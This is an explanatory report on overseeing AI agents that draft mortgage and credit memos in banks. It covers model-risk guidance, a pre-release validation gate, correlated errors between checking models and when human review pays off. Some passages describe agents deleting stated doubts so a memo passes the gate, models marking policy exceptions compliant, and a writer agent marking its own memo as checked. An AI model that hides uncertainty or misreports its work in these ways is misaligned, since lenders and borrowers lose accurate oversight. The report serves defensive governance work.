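The approver uses the validation report and the risk tier to decide whether to approve the system, approve it with conditions or reject it. A named person should be accountable for the decision, because members of a committee may each assume that another has read the report. But a named person can also have the wrong incentives. The head of mortgage lending, for example, may have a bonus that depends on faster decisions, so someone outside that business should be able to refuse approval.

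Monitoring uses evidence gathered after launch, including corrected memos, overrides, complaints and eventually defaults. Its warnings should trigger action. For example, a rule could require the bank to suspend the agent if income errors exceed a set rate. Morrison Foerster reports that the OCC's framework covers both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Rare events matter because an agent may read nearly every payslip correctly and still misread the few that belong to seasonal workers.

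Override rates are hard to interpret on their own. If officers override 12% of the agent's recommendations in its first month and 3% a year later, the agent may have improved or the officers may have stopped checking. To find out, the bank has to examine a sample of the recommendations that officers accepted.

Reapproval starts with a notice that something has changed. Someone must then decide whether to repeat all, some or none of the tests. The process fails if the bank never considers the combined effect of many small changes, or if it counts only changes to the software.

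FinBox's *Human oversight for agentic systems isn't one-size-fits-all* describes a financial technology company that had trained a model to screen applicants for cash management accounts, using data from venture-backed startups and mid-sized companies. The company then started accepting small businesses, which had different risks and paperwork, but kept the same review. Over two years, it approved hundreds of accounts, including some that had been flagged for possible manipulation. Holders of these accounts attempted more than $15 million in transactions with funds that had not cleared. The regulator fined the company $900,000.

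FinBox, which sells lending software, concludes that riskier customers need closer review. That seems right, but the company could also have caught the problem earlier by limiting the model's stated purpose to the original customer groups. The move into small business would then have been a reason to validate the model again.

### The US guidance that leaves agents out

Until 2026, the main US reference for this work was guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and the three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendor products. The OCC expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also matter to smaller banks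 with many or complex models.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". The agency also withdrew several related documents, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, and it excludes rule-based software with no such theory behind it. A traffic light built from managers' if-then rules, like those in the German banks, would probably not count as a model. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, because these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". It may therefore cover a default score but not the AI agent that reports the score to an underwriter in a memo.

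Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argues that this exclusion leaves banks to govern their riskiest and least understood systems without rules to follow, and wants the agencies to reverse it. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general have also urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies. However, detailed rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be out of date. Stanley (2026) accepts in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators see definitive guidance as impractical, but argues that banks still have to deal with the risks.

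Both sides may overstate the effect of excluding agents from the principles. Banks can ignore the principles without criticism, so covering agents would have done little to hold back innovation or protect borrowers. In practice, validators lose a common starting point and now have to work out for themselves which older methods still apply.

In April, the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) noted in May that they had given no timeline. PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) reported that federal model-risk guidance still did not cover generative AI in mid-September. A request for information only collects comments, so any new guidance would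 take longer.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The title follows a recent executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what the government previously called artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary banking software. The framework covers credit decisions, among other activities, and the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to conventional models.

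One of its 16 components concerns human oversight. Morrison Foerster summarises the two arrangements it describes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank uses it. With a human on the loop, a person actively monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The bank may choose how much to involve people based on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, the volume of work and whether the action can be reversed.

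An underwriter who signs each mortgage memo is in the loop. The law firm's summary mentions authority and practical ability to intervene only in its description of the human on the loop, so an underwriter with two minutes per memo and no power to refuse it would still count as in the loop. Examiners who want to know whether the review is real will still have to ask whether the underwriter has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

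Examiners can ask questions, but the OCC's framework gives them little to enforce. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations for banks and that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Banks will probably still read it closely, since it shows them what examiners may ask about.

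On 23 November, Better Markets criticised the OCC's AI framework for not addressing the risk that AI models will reject creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and for leaving banks to decide how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). The group gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all. In a broader report the week before, it had called for an explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. The OCC does not appear to have replied publicly.

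The criticism is about supervision more than gaps in the law. US lenders must already give specific reasons for a refusal, as Better Markets itself pointed out in August. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework also states that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations and that the opacity of AI may make an outcome harder to explain. But an examiner could follow this general reminder without ever testing whether the stated reasons match what the model did. An examiner could test that by sampling refusals and comparing each letter with the factors behind the score.

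Better Markets also complained that the framework omits the basic principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for their bank's risks. The law firm's summary mentions them only as people who "may" set a risk appetite and identify accountable executives, which is weaker than making them responsible.

### State examiners and India's central bank

State supervisors have gone further than the federal agencies in one respect. On 16 September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors published a resource for examiners that covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies, according to its release on Targeted News Service. The resource includes generative AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that it sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that state agencies supervise about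 79% of US banks. Few US banks have more than $30 billion in assets, so the resource may reach many lenders that the federal guidance mostly does not. *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that by November, states were making AI part of routine examinations and giving companies clearer expectations for documenting its use.

The Reserve Bank of India's draft framework on AI model risk puts more emphasis on how people use a system's output. According to FinBox, the draft ties the depth of validation to a model's risk and importance, and a lender cannot call a model low-risk just because its logic is simple. Less important models can have lighter documentation and simpler monitoring. The draft was still open for consultation when FinBox wrote about it, so the details may change.

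Under the draft, lenders should consider both a model's autonomy and how heavily they rely on its output before a human steps in. The two can differ a great deal. A credit score has no autonomy, since it takes no action, but a bank that refuses almost everyone with a poor score relies on it heavily. An agent might take ten steps on its own to collect documents, yet have little influence if the officer then reads them and does the analysis. A lender that looked only at autonomy would put the score in too low a tier.

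FinBox also reports that the draft treats automation bias and decision fatigue as core risks that lenders must reduce. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's oversight component mentions neither. If the Indian central bank keeps this requirement, a lender seeking approval for an agent would have to consider how many memos each officer will review in a day, as well as how often the agent gets the income right.

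## Checking each AI output before an officer sees it

An approved agent will still write some wrong memos, so the lender needs to check each one before an officer sees it. Some published designs lack this check. In Anthropic's reference agents for financial services, each draft is "staged for human sign-off", but Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, found no step that systematically checks a draft's facts against its sources. Without that step, catching errors is left entirely to the person who reads the draft.

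Suppose the mortgage agent has drafted a memo recommending approval. A full gate would run the checks below in order. The sequence combines parts of several prototypes, none of which runs every check.

| Check | Catches | Misses | Best done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the model version and permissions | A model that the vendor has replaced; an agent reading data it has no right to use | Mistakes by the approved version | Fixed rules |
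| 2. Check that inputs are complete and where they came from | A missing payslip; an expired valuation | A convincing forgery | Fixed rules, with a person for suspected forgeries |
| 3. Recompute figures | Wrong sums and ratios | A correct sum of wrong inputs | Fixed rules |
| 4. Trace each factual claim to a document | An income figure that contradicts the payslip | A debt that the memo leaves out | A second model to find the passage, fixed rules to compare figures |
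| 5. Test against lending policy | A breached limit; an undocumented exception | Risks that the policy does not cover | Fixed rules for limits, a second model for wording, a person for judgement |
| 6. Flag unusual or uncertain cases | An applicant unlike those in the model's data | A confident mistake on an ordinary file | Fixed rules to flag, a person to decide |
| 7. Compare stated reasons with the score | A memo that blames short employment when debts lowered the score | A wrong score with accurate reasons | Fixed rules for the score's factors, a second model for the memo's text |
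| 8. Log the result | A release that leaves no record | Whether anyone read the memo | Fixed rules |

The gate then releases the memo to the officer, returns it to the agent for correction, holds it until someone supplies what is missing, or escalates it to a specialist.

### Versions, permissions and documents

Fixed rules suit the early checks because the answers are already on record. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for such rules because identical inputs should always produce identical decisions. It allows a second model to contribute, but only as a step that the rules then assess. A lender can rerun a fixed rule for an auditor and get the same answer. The version check still depends on the vendor, since it won't detect a change to the model if the vendor keeps the old name.

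*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate of this type for business agents in general. The gate denies an action if any matching rule forbids it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a rule requires review, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule matches. It allows all other actions. The gate requires specific types of evidence, so ten bank statements cannot replace a missing payslip, and an agent gains nothing by leaving out an unfavourable document. It also checks each document's age, signature and consistency with other evidence.

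In 60,000 synthetic cases, the software never allowed an action that it should have stopped. This is good evidence that it applies its rules correctly, but weak evidence that a lender's rules would be right. On 150 separate cases based on EU and Austrian regulation, the rule-based systems were more cautious than two human annotators, and a language model came closer to the humans' answers. A lender that relies on fixed rules should therefore expect to send more acceptable cases to people for review.

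Completeness also depends on the case. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) describes an agent that looks for missing decisive facts as it routes an application to acceptance, rejection or referral. For a mortgage, a salaried applicant might need three payslips, while a self-employed applicant might need two years of accounts, so the gate must first correctly identify the type of applicant.

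### Figures and facts

Ordinary software should recompute the figures, because language models still miss arithmetic mistakes. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, used a program to write 300 credit memos with known defects and asked four models to check each memo against six requirements. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B caught 69% of the arithmetic defects, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 75%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught 98%. A simple calculation would catch all of them, but the check must first extract the right figures, which is harder.

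Contradictions are harder to catch when they come with an explanation. One of Liu's memos gives monthly income as NT$37,000, then says that the affordability test used NT$31,700 after deducting overtime. The test was required to use the stated income, even though the deduction sounds prudent. Qwen3.5 27B caught 97% of contradictions without an explanation and 73% of those with one. Haiku caught 95% and 79%, and Sonnet caught every contradiction of both kinds. This is a concern for credit memos because an agent's job includes explaining its figures.

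To trace facts, the gate must split a memo into separate claims, find the relevant passage for each and check that the claim and the passage describe the same thing. Gross pay on a payslip cannot confirm a claim about net pay, nor can a yearly total confirm a monthly one. Luo and colleagues used this method on 1,440 investment memos written by four AI agents. Official company documents contradicted 1.2% to 1.8% of the 77,272 claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

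The difference comes from the number of claims in a memo. If each of n claims has an independent probability p of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Claude Code's memos averaged about 50 claims, with an error rate of 1.28% per claim. If errors occurred independently, 47% of memos would contain at least one. The actual figure was 41%, because errors tended to cluster in the same memos. A vendor could truthfully advertise an agent as 98.7% accurate even though two in five of its memos contained an error. Some of those errors would be trivial, since the count includes errors of any severity.

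A claim may also be impossible to confirm or refute. The average memo had between three and five such claims, so a gate that held every memo with one would probably hold most of them. It makes more sense to hold only memos with contradictions and give the officer a list of the unresolved claims. Unresolved claims can still be dangerous. Some of the investment memos presented events from after the reporting period as established facts, and no sentence in the documents directly contradicted them.

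The tracing software makes mistakes too. When people reviewed 200 of the contradictions it reported, they confirmed 188. For claims the software marked as verified, Luo and colleagues leave the corresponding results blank, although a false "verified" is the more dangerous mistake in a check that decides what an officer sees.

Tracing starts from what is in the memo, so it cannot find a debt that the agent left out. To find omitted debts, the gate has to list every loan in the bank statements and credit bureau report and look for each one in the memo. Liu's test did not include omissions.

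### Lending policy

Erste Bank in Austria has tried an automated policy check on real applications for corporate loans. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype in which a language model first turns the bank's written policy into separate rules. It then compares each application with each rule and returns one of five verdicts: compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information or manual review required. Experts can correct the rules once, before the system applies them to any borrower. In five runs, the model produced 34 to 36 rules from 90 paragraphs, and each run included all 16 rules an expert considered critical.

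Voboril then tested the prototype on 11 applications with 13 known policy exceptions, and it flagged 11 of the exceptions. In one of the two misses, the application listed covenants (the borrower's promises to the bank) from an earlier loan. The model could not determine whether they applied to the new loan and did not flag that covenants were missing. The prototype also found problems that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral.

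However, 106 of the 396 checks returned something other than "compliant", nearly ten per application, which is a lot to read. Some repeated the same problem under different rules and others were wrong, but Voboril did not count the false alarms. The bank chose these 11 applications because they had exceptions, so ordinary ones should produce fewer findings. Even so, holding a file for every finding would delay many sound loans.

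### Unusual cases and stated reasons

A gate can flag an applicant whose income, property or type of work falls outside the range of the model's data. It can also run the same model several times and compare the answers. In Liu's test, three answers to the same question disagreed in 39% of cases for the smallest model, 11% for Haiku and under 1% for Sonnet. Disagreement is a useful warning, but this check won't catch a model that misreads a payslip the same way every time. How unusual a case must be before it goes to a specialist is a separate decision.

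The check on reasons matters when one model calculates the score and another writes the memo. A method called SHAP breaks a score into a starting value plus a contribution from each piece of information. If card debt raised an applicant's estimated risk the most but the memo gives a short employment history as the reason, the gate should return the memo. SHAP describes how the model reached its score, so a memo that matches it does not show that the debt would cause a default.

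### Keeping a complete record

A common way to protect a log is to give each entry a code calculated from its own content and the previous entry's code. Anyone who changes an old entry breaks the chain. But Shaw (2026) points out in *No Decision Without a Record* that a chain still looks intact when its newest entries are missing. The solution is to save each record before returning the decision.

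Shaw tested a system that works this way by crashing, freezing and disconnecting its parts during 155,946 requests. Every decision the system returned had a record. With a faster database setting that confirmed entries before writing them to disk, seven decisions disappeared from the log, but the chain still passed verification. The safer setting is slower, but the system still typically handled about 58 decisions a second with it on a laptop, far more than a lender with 20,000 memos a year would need.

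The log also contained 287 decisions that never reached the software that requested them, so an entry marked "released" does not prove that the memo arrived, let alone that an officer read it.

### Doubts that the gate may hide

Returning a faulty memo to the agent can hide uncertainty from the officer. If the gate rejects a sentence about uncertain income, the agent may delete it, and the next version will pass without mentioning the doubt. Luo and colleagues propose a revision loop with a limited number of attempts and a set way to handle insufficient evidence, but they have not tested it.

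Existing results support the worry that filtering hides useful doubts. For the other exception that Erste Bank's prototype missed, the model correctly identified that it applied, but gave the verdict "compliant" because the application already mentioned it. An officer who saw only the verdict would have missed the exception. In Liu's test, Haiku caught 93% of defects when at least one of three answers had to report a fault, and 84% when at least two had to. Requiring two discarded correct warnings, but also cut false alarms from 2.9% to 0.3%.

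Luo and colleagues also cite field research by Jung Ho Choi and Chloe Xie in which accounting professionals concentrated their checks where the AI signalled low confidence. Officers who work the same way would lose that guidance if the gate removed those signals. This does not prove that officers decide better when they see every doubt, and a long list of trivial doubts could make a serious one easy to miss. A reasonable compromise is to release a memo with its unresolved material doubts attached and keep the earlier drafts and failed checks in the log.

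### What makes a gate binding

A gate is binding only if the memo cannot reach the officer without passing it, so outputs must stay on hold by default, even when the gate breaks down. Shaw calls this "fail-closed", as opposed to "fail-open", where work continues without a decision and the system records the gap. The product in Shaw's tests fails open unless the customer changes the setting. A lender that buys a gate should check this setting before relying on it, and should accept that a breakdown will delay loans if the gate fails closed.

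The agent must also have no way to reach the officer except through the gate. If it can email its draft, save it to the loan file or answer the officer's questions in a chat window, the officer may learn its recommendation before the gate has checked it. The agent should be able to write only to a holding area, and the officer's screen should show only what the gate has released. Singapore's framework for AI agents recommends a similar restriction, which Inside Privacy describes as least-privilege access to tools and data.

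Finally, the agent that writes the memo and the software that checks it need separate identities and permissions, so that the writer cannot mark its own memo as passed or edit it after approval. *CreditXAI* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for rating companies in which one of seven agents supervises the others. The supervisor monitors what they receive and produce, but it is a gate only if the final rating cannot go out without its approval. All seven agents also run on the same language model, so they could make the same mistakes even with separate identities.

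Regulators have concentrated on AI agents that take actions. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published a paper on authorising agents' actions, checking them before execution and recording them. The paper does not set supervisory expectations, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Fintech News Singapore reports that it is aimed at agents that can take actions such as approving credit applications, not at those that only produce recommendations for human review. An agent that drafts memos would therefore fall outside its main focus. MAS has since issued guidelines on AI risk that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Their oversight requirements take effect on 7 October 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert.

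### CredWise, a documented prototype

*CredWise* includes several parts of such a gate. It keeps four kinds of evidence apart: the model's probability and the factors behind it, passages from the lending policy, database results, and a summary for the reviewer. This helps an officer tell a calculated score from a sentence that a language model wrote. The database component can read only approved tables and cannot change them.

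The prototype's default model learned from loans that the US platform Lending Club issued between 2007 and 2016, and its final test used 56,311 loans from 2018. Recalibrating the model's raw probabilities cut the expected calibration error, a weighted average of the gaps between predicted and actual default rates, from 28.6 percentage points to 5.9. For one applicant, the estimated probability of default fell from 90% to 61%.

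That is a large improvement, but a six-point error is still half of the 11.8% cut-off in the earlier loan example. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, also fell from 0.216 to 0.127. Giving every borrower the 2018 average default rate of 15.75% would have scored 0.133, so the calibrated model was only about 4% better than that.

*CredWise* predicts default when the calibrated probability reaches 23%. This rule flagged 22,091 of the 2018 loans, of which 16,342 did not default. It also missed 3,118 of the 8,867 loans that defaulted. An officer who refused every flagged applicant would have turned away nearly three borrowers who did not default for each one who did.

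The prototype sent the question to the right component in 43 of 45 cases, such as a policy question to the policy search. This routing does not decide which applications need a person. The policy search ranked the right section first for 26 of 28 questions, all drawn from a single policy document.

*CredWise* tested the complete package of evidence on one applicant, checking only that the expected parts were present and correctly connected. It did not test what happens when the score and the policy conflict, or how often the package is wrong. Above all, no officer made decisions with it, so the results cannot show whether the separate evidence would help an officer notice a bad recommendation.

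### A system in which agents approve loans

*MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a larger role. Some prepare the applicant's data, others assess risks and possible rewards, and a final agent makes the approval decision. On 200 cases from a German credit dataset, the best version was right 60% of the time, compared with 45.5% for one of its models working alone. Jajoo and colleagues attribute the improvement to dividing the work so that later agents check earlier assessments.

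The system's 60% accuracy is lower than the 66% that a lender would have achieved by approving everyone, since the reported precision and recall imply that 132 of the 200 applicants were good risks. These figures also imply that the system identified only 10 of the 68 bad risks. Newer language models may do better than the old ones it used, but a lender should make the same comparison before paying for a team of agents.

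Jajoo and colleagues also switched the gender of 115 male applicants to female and changed nothing else. The outcome changed in 14 cases. Most gate checks would miss this, because each memo might be complete, accurate and consistent with policy. A lender would have to run the same file twice, changing only the gender, to find it.

### What a gate does to 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are materially wrong. The gate stops 35 of these, but also holds 38 sound ones.

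| | Wrong | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's recommendations | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the gate | 35 | 38 | 73 |
| Released to officers | 15 | 912 | 927 |

Wrong recommendations fall from 5% to 1.6% of those that reach an officer, but staff have to examine 73 files, about half of which have nothing wrong with them.

The example gate catches 70% of wrong recommendations and holds 4% of sound ones. These figures are invented, but Liu's results give some idea of what is realistic. Qwen3.5 27B caught 79% of defects with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, Haiku caught 83% with 1.3%, and Sonnet caught 99% with none. However, Liu counted each requirement separately, and if false alarms were independent, six checks with a 4.7% rate would hold about a quarter of all sound memos. The test memos were also short, and every defect was visible in the text. A real gate has to deal with forged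 payslips and missing debts, so even the best model could catch far fewer errors than in the test.

Dividing the work among several agents does not clearly help. When Liu gave three agents two requirements each, three of the four models caught more defects, but all four raised more false alarms and used over twice as much text. According to Liu's summary, asking about one type of error at a time had a similar effect on the financial documents in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026). If 5% of the items checked have a defect, Liu's figures imply that the division is worthwhile only when a missed defect is at least 4 to 15 times as harmful as a false alarm, depending on the model. A defect that leads to a bad loan could easily be that harmful, unlike a misspelt employer's name.

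### When both models misread the same document

The result is worse if the checking model shares the first model's mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations come from one payslip format, where the agent reads the total for the year so far as monthly pay. The checking model misreads it the same way and passes all 20. If it still catches 70% of the other 30, it stops 21. Officers now receive 941 recommendations, of which 29 are wrong, almost twice as many as before. The gate also holds 59 files instead of 73, so a manager who looks only at the number of holds may think the agent has improved.

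A second checking model would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. If their mistakes were independent and the second model also caught 70% of errors, it would reduce the original 15 missed errors to between four and five. If it misread the payslips too, about 23 errors would remain.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that models share errors. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. Models that judged other models' answers also marked mistakes they shared as correct. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models tested are now old, but this pattern gives little reason to expect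 better ones to be more independent.

Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem of shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. These were exam-style questions, so the figures do not predict how often two models will misread a payslip, but they are a reason not to count each extra model as an independent check.

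It is better to give the gate different evidence. In the payslip example, a fixed rule could compare the stated income with salary deposits in the applicant's bank account. If the rule caught 15 of the 20 shared errors without adding false alarms, only 14 wrong recommendations would reach officers. The checker should also extract the income before it sees the agent's figure. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents can reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, and this is more likely when the checker starts from the agent's answer.

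### The effect of a "checked" label

Officers may read a memo less carefully if it is labelled as checked by the gate. The accounting research gives some indirect support for this, since professionals who concentrate on low-confidence passages presumably spend less time on the rest. The tests of *CredWise*, Erste Bank's prototype and Liu's reviewers measured what the software produced, not how officers responded to it, so they cannot show whether a label has this effect.

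Suppose, in the example, that staff correct every wrong recommendation the gate stops, and that an officer working without a gate would catch half of the 50 errors, leaving 25. With the gate, only 15 errors reach the officer, so the result is better even if the officer stops checking altogether. But if both models misread the payslips, 29 errors get through the gate, and an officer who trusted the label completely would do worse than one who had no gate. Complete trust would also worsen the result in the original example for an officer who could catch 80% of errors unaided, because that officer would have left only ten without the gate.

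A more specific label might reduce the risk. It could read "income matches salary deposits; employment gap not checked" instead of "checked". With this label, the officer can see where to look, but none of these projects has tested it on officers, and some may still treat it as a sign that they can go ahead.

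## Deciding which cases need human judgement

A memo can pass every check without settling whether the lender should make the loan. An officer's judgement could change the decision on some applications but almost certainly not on many others, so the lender has to choose which cases a person decides.

| A person reviews | Can catch | Will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, before the decision | Any mistake that the officer has the knowledge and time to notice | Whatever a hurried officer overlooks |
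| Only uncertain cases | Mistakes about borderline applicants | Confident mistakes |
| Only refusals | Good borrowers whom the system would turn away | Bad loans that the system approves |
| Only large loans | The most expensive single mistakes | A small error repeated across thousands of small loans |
| A sample, after the decision | Patterns, such as a payslip format that the agent misreads | Most individual mistakes, and all of them too late to prevent |

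Lenders can combine these options. The German yellow light is an example of setting aside uncertain cases, which computer scientists call selective classification. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) raises two questions that a lender should ask about such a system. One is whether it sets aside one class of cases more than another, which would be a problem if it kept sending good borrowers with irregular incomes to a slow manual queue. The other is how it behaves on unfamiliar data, since it could give a confident score to a type of applicant it had never seen.

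Sampling takes little effort, but like validation tests, it reveals little about rare errors. Lonkar (2026) calculates in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* that a reviewer would need about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.1%. Files that share a handful of payslip templates are far from independent.

### The break-even probability

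Let m be the profit on a repaid loan, L the loss on a failed one and p the probability of default. Approving the loan earns (1 − p)m − pL on average. Refusing it earns nothing, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, insists on this last point, because people who count missed profits as costs easily end up measuring different outcomes from different baselines. Approval and refusal are equally good when (1 − p)m = pL, so the break-even probability is

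p* = m / (m + L).

With m = €800 and L = €6,000, p* is about 11.8%, the cut-off from the earlier loan example. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of L to m, so a loan ten times as large has the same cut-off if its profit and loss are also ten times as large.

The formula assumes that the lender has enough money for every loan worth making. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) uses a fuller version of credit costs, in which a lender that refuses one applicant lends the money to another. If the second applicant has a 5% chance of default, that loan earns 0.95 × 800 − 0.05 × 6,000 = €460 on average. The first loan now has to earn more than €460 on average, instead of more than zero, so the cut-off falls to a 5% chance of default.

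### When a review pays for itself

Suppose an officer could see the future. Below p* the system approves, so the officer would save the lender L on each borrower who was going to default, which is worth pL on average. Above p* the system refuses, and the officer would rescue the profit on each applicant who was going to repay, worth (1 − p)m. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth

min(pL, (1 − p)m).

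This rises from zero to a peak of about €706 at p* and then falls back to zero.

Real officers recover only part of it, and they also overturn some good recommendations. Let r be the share they recover after subtracting the damage from their own mistakes, and c the cost of a review. Review pays when

r × min(pL, (1 − p)m) > c.

If officers recover 10% of the possible gain (r = 10%) and a review costs €40, perfect knowledge has to be worth more than €400 for the review to pay for itself. It is worth that much when p is between about 6.7% and 50%. If r is 5%, perfect knowledge would have to be worth more than €800, which is above its maximum, so review never pays for itself. Whether any review is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether r is 5% or 10%, and the lender can only find that out by measuring it.

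Loan size greatly affects which cases are worth reviewing. If m = €8,000, L = €60,000 and r = 10%, and a review takes three times as long and costs €120, review pays for itself when the probability of default is between 2% and 85%. This is a good reason to have a person decide nearly all large loans.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) derives a similar rule with two thresholds. The system decides alone below the lower threshold and above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. The paper treats both kinds of error as equally serious, so human review is most valuable for the cases closest to 50%. A lender that copied that setting would spend its officers' time on applicants who are more than four times as risky as its cut-off allows.

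Lonkar applies the same logic to single facts, which suits an agent's memo. Suppose a wrong income figure costs the lender €1,000 on average, a check costs €40, and 2% of figures are still wrong after checking. Checking then costs an average of €60 per figure, €40 for the check and €20 for remaining errors, so it is worthwhile when the figure has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. With a perfect checker, the threshold would be 4%, which is the cost of the check divided by the loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses that simpler rule to decide when a system should send a doubtful answer to a person.

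All these calculations assume calibrated probabilities. If a model's estimates are twice the true probabilities of default, a band set at 6.7% to 50% will contain applicants whose true probabilities are between 3.3% and 25%. The calculations also assume that the lender knows m, L and c, and that r is the same for every file. The assumption about r is the least realistic.

### Why the officer's share is not constant

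An officer may know something useful about an applicant and still have no effect on the decision. Suppose an officer gets a bad impression of 60% of the applicants who would default and 20% of those who would repay. If an applicant's estimated probability of default is 2%, a bad impression raises it to 5.8%. The lender should still approve, so the review was wasted. If the estimate is 10%, the same impression raises it to 25%, and the lender should refuse.

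With these invented figures, the officer's opinion can change the decision only when p is between about 4.3% and 21%. Review is worth its €40 cost only when p is between 5.3% and 19.7%. This officer recovers 40% of the value of perfect knowledge when p is at the cut-off, but none of it when p is 40%. The simpler rule, with r fixed at 10%, would still have sent the applicant with a p of 40% for review.

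Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, prove that consulting a person has value only if something the person might report would change the best action. They also tested this on chest X-rays, with five radiologists and an image model. When they set the cut-off at a probability of 5/6, the radiologist's reading would not have changed the best decision in 97% of the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most. Strong disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to send a file to an officer.

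Another of their tests is closer to lending because it treated missing a disease as five times as bad as a false alarm, which put the cut-off at about 17%. The radiologists could review only 10% of the images. Choosing images at random improved the average result by 0.053 points, choosing those closest to 50% by 0.077, and choosing those closest to the 17% cut-off by 0.097. Predicting what each radiologist would add raised the gain only slightly, to 0.100. The size of these gains may not carry over to loans, but a lender could probably get most of the benefit by ranking files by their distance from its own p*.

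### What the rule leaves out

The formula counts only the lender's money, but a wrongly refused applicant may lose a home or pay far more to borrow elsewhere. If the lender keeps its cut-off but counts another €800 of harm for each good borrower it turns away, review with an r of 10% is worth its cost up to 75% instead of 50%. A fair account would also include the harm to borrowers who receive loans they cannot repay, which would strengthen the case for reviewing approvals.

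Legal duties don't depend on the applicant's probability of default. Where EU law lets a lender automate a refusal, the applicant can usually still demand human intervention, whether that probability is 12% or 80%. The lender cannot reject the request because a review is unlikely to be worth its cost.

The rule's most awkward gap is that it skips cases where the model is confidently wrong because its data fields cannot express the facts. Suppose a model had given the man with the severance pay a 60% probability of default because its data showed no income. The rule would not send his case for review. If his true probability was 3%, refusing him would cost the lender an expected €596, though an officer could have learned the facts from one document. A convincing forged payslip causes the opposite mistake, a low predicted probability of default for a bad loan, and the rule skips that file too.

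Moving the thresholds does little for such cases, since their scores give no sign of a problem. They need to reach an officer by another route: a request from the applicant, a flag from an advisor, a fact that fits no field on the form, or random selection. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* also warns that routing by decision value can take review away from whole groups of people, and recommends checking which groups lose it.

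### Should a person review every refusal?

The best argument for human review of refused applications is that the lender never learns which of those applicants would have repaid, and a model trained on approved loans lacks that information too. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, scored 264 refused applicants with its existing model. None came out as low-risk, which the study takes as a sign that the refusals were sound. This is weak evidence, because the model had no repayment data on refused applicants either.

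One argument against reviewing refusals is that most of those far above the cut-off are correct on the lender's terms, and officers can easily make things worse. An officer who overturns 17 refusals breaks even only if no more than two of those borrowers default, since it takes 15 profits of €800 to cover two losses of €6,000. The reviews are an additional cost. At €40 each, 100 reviews use up the profit on five repaid loans. Officers who review only refusals can also add loans but never remove one.

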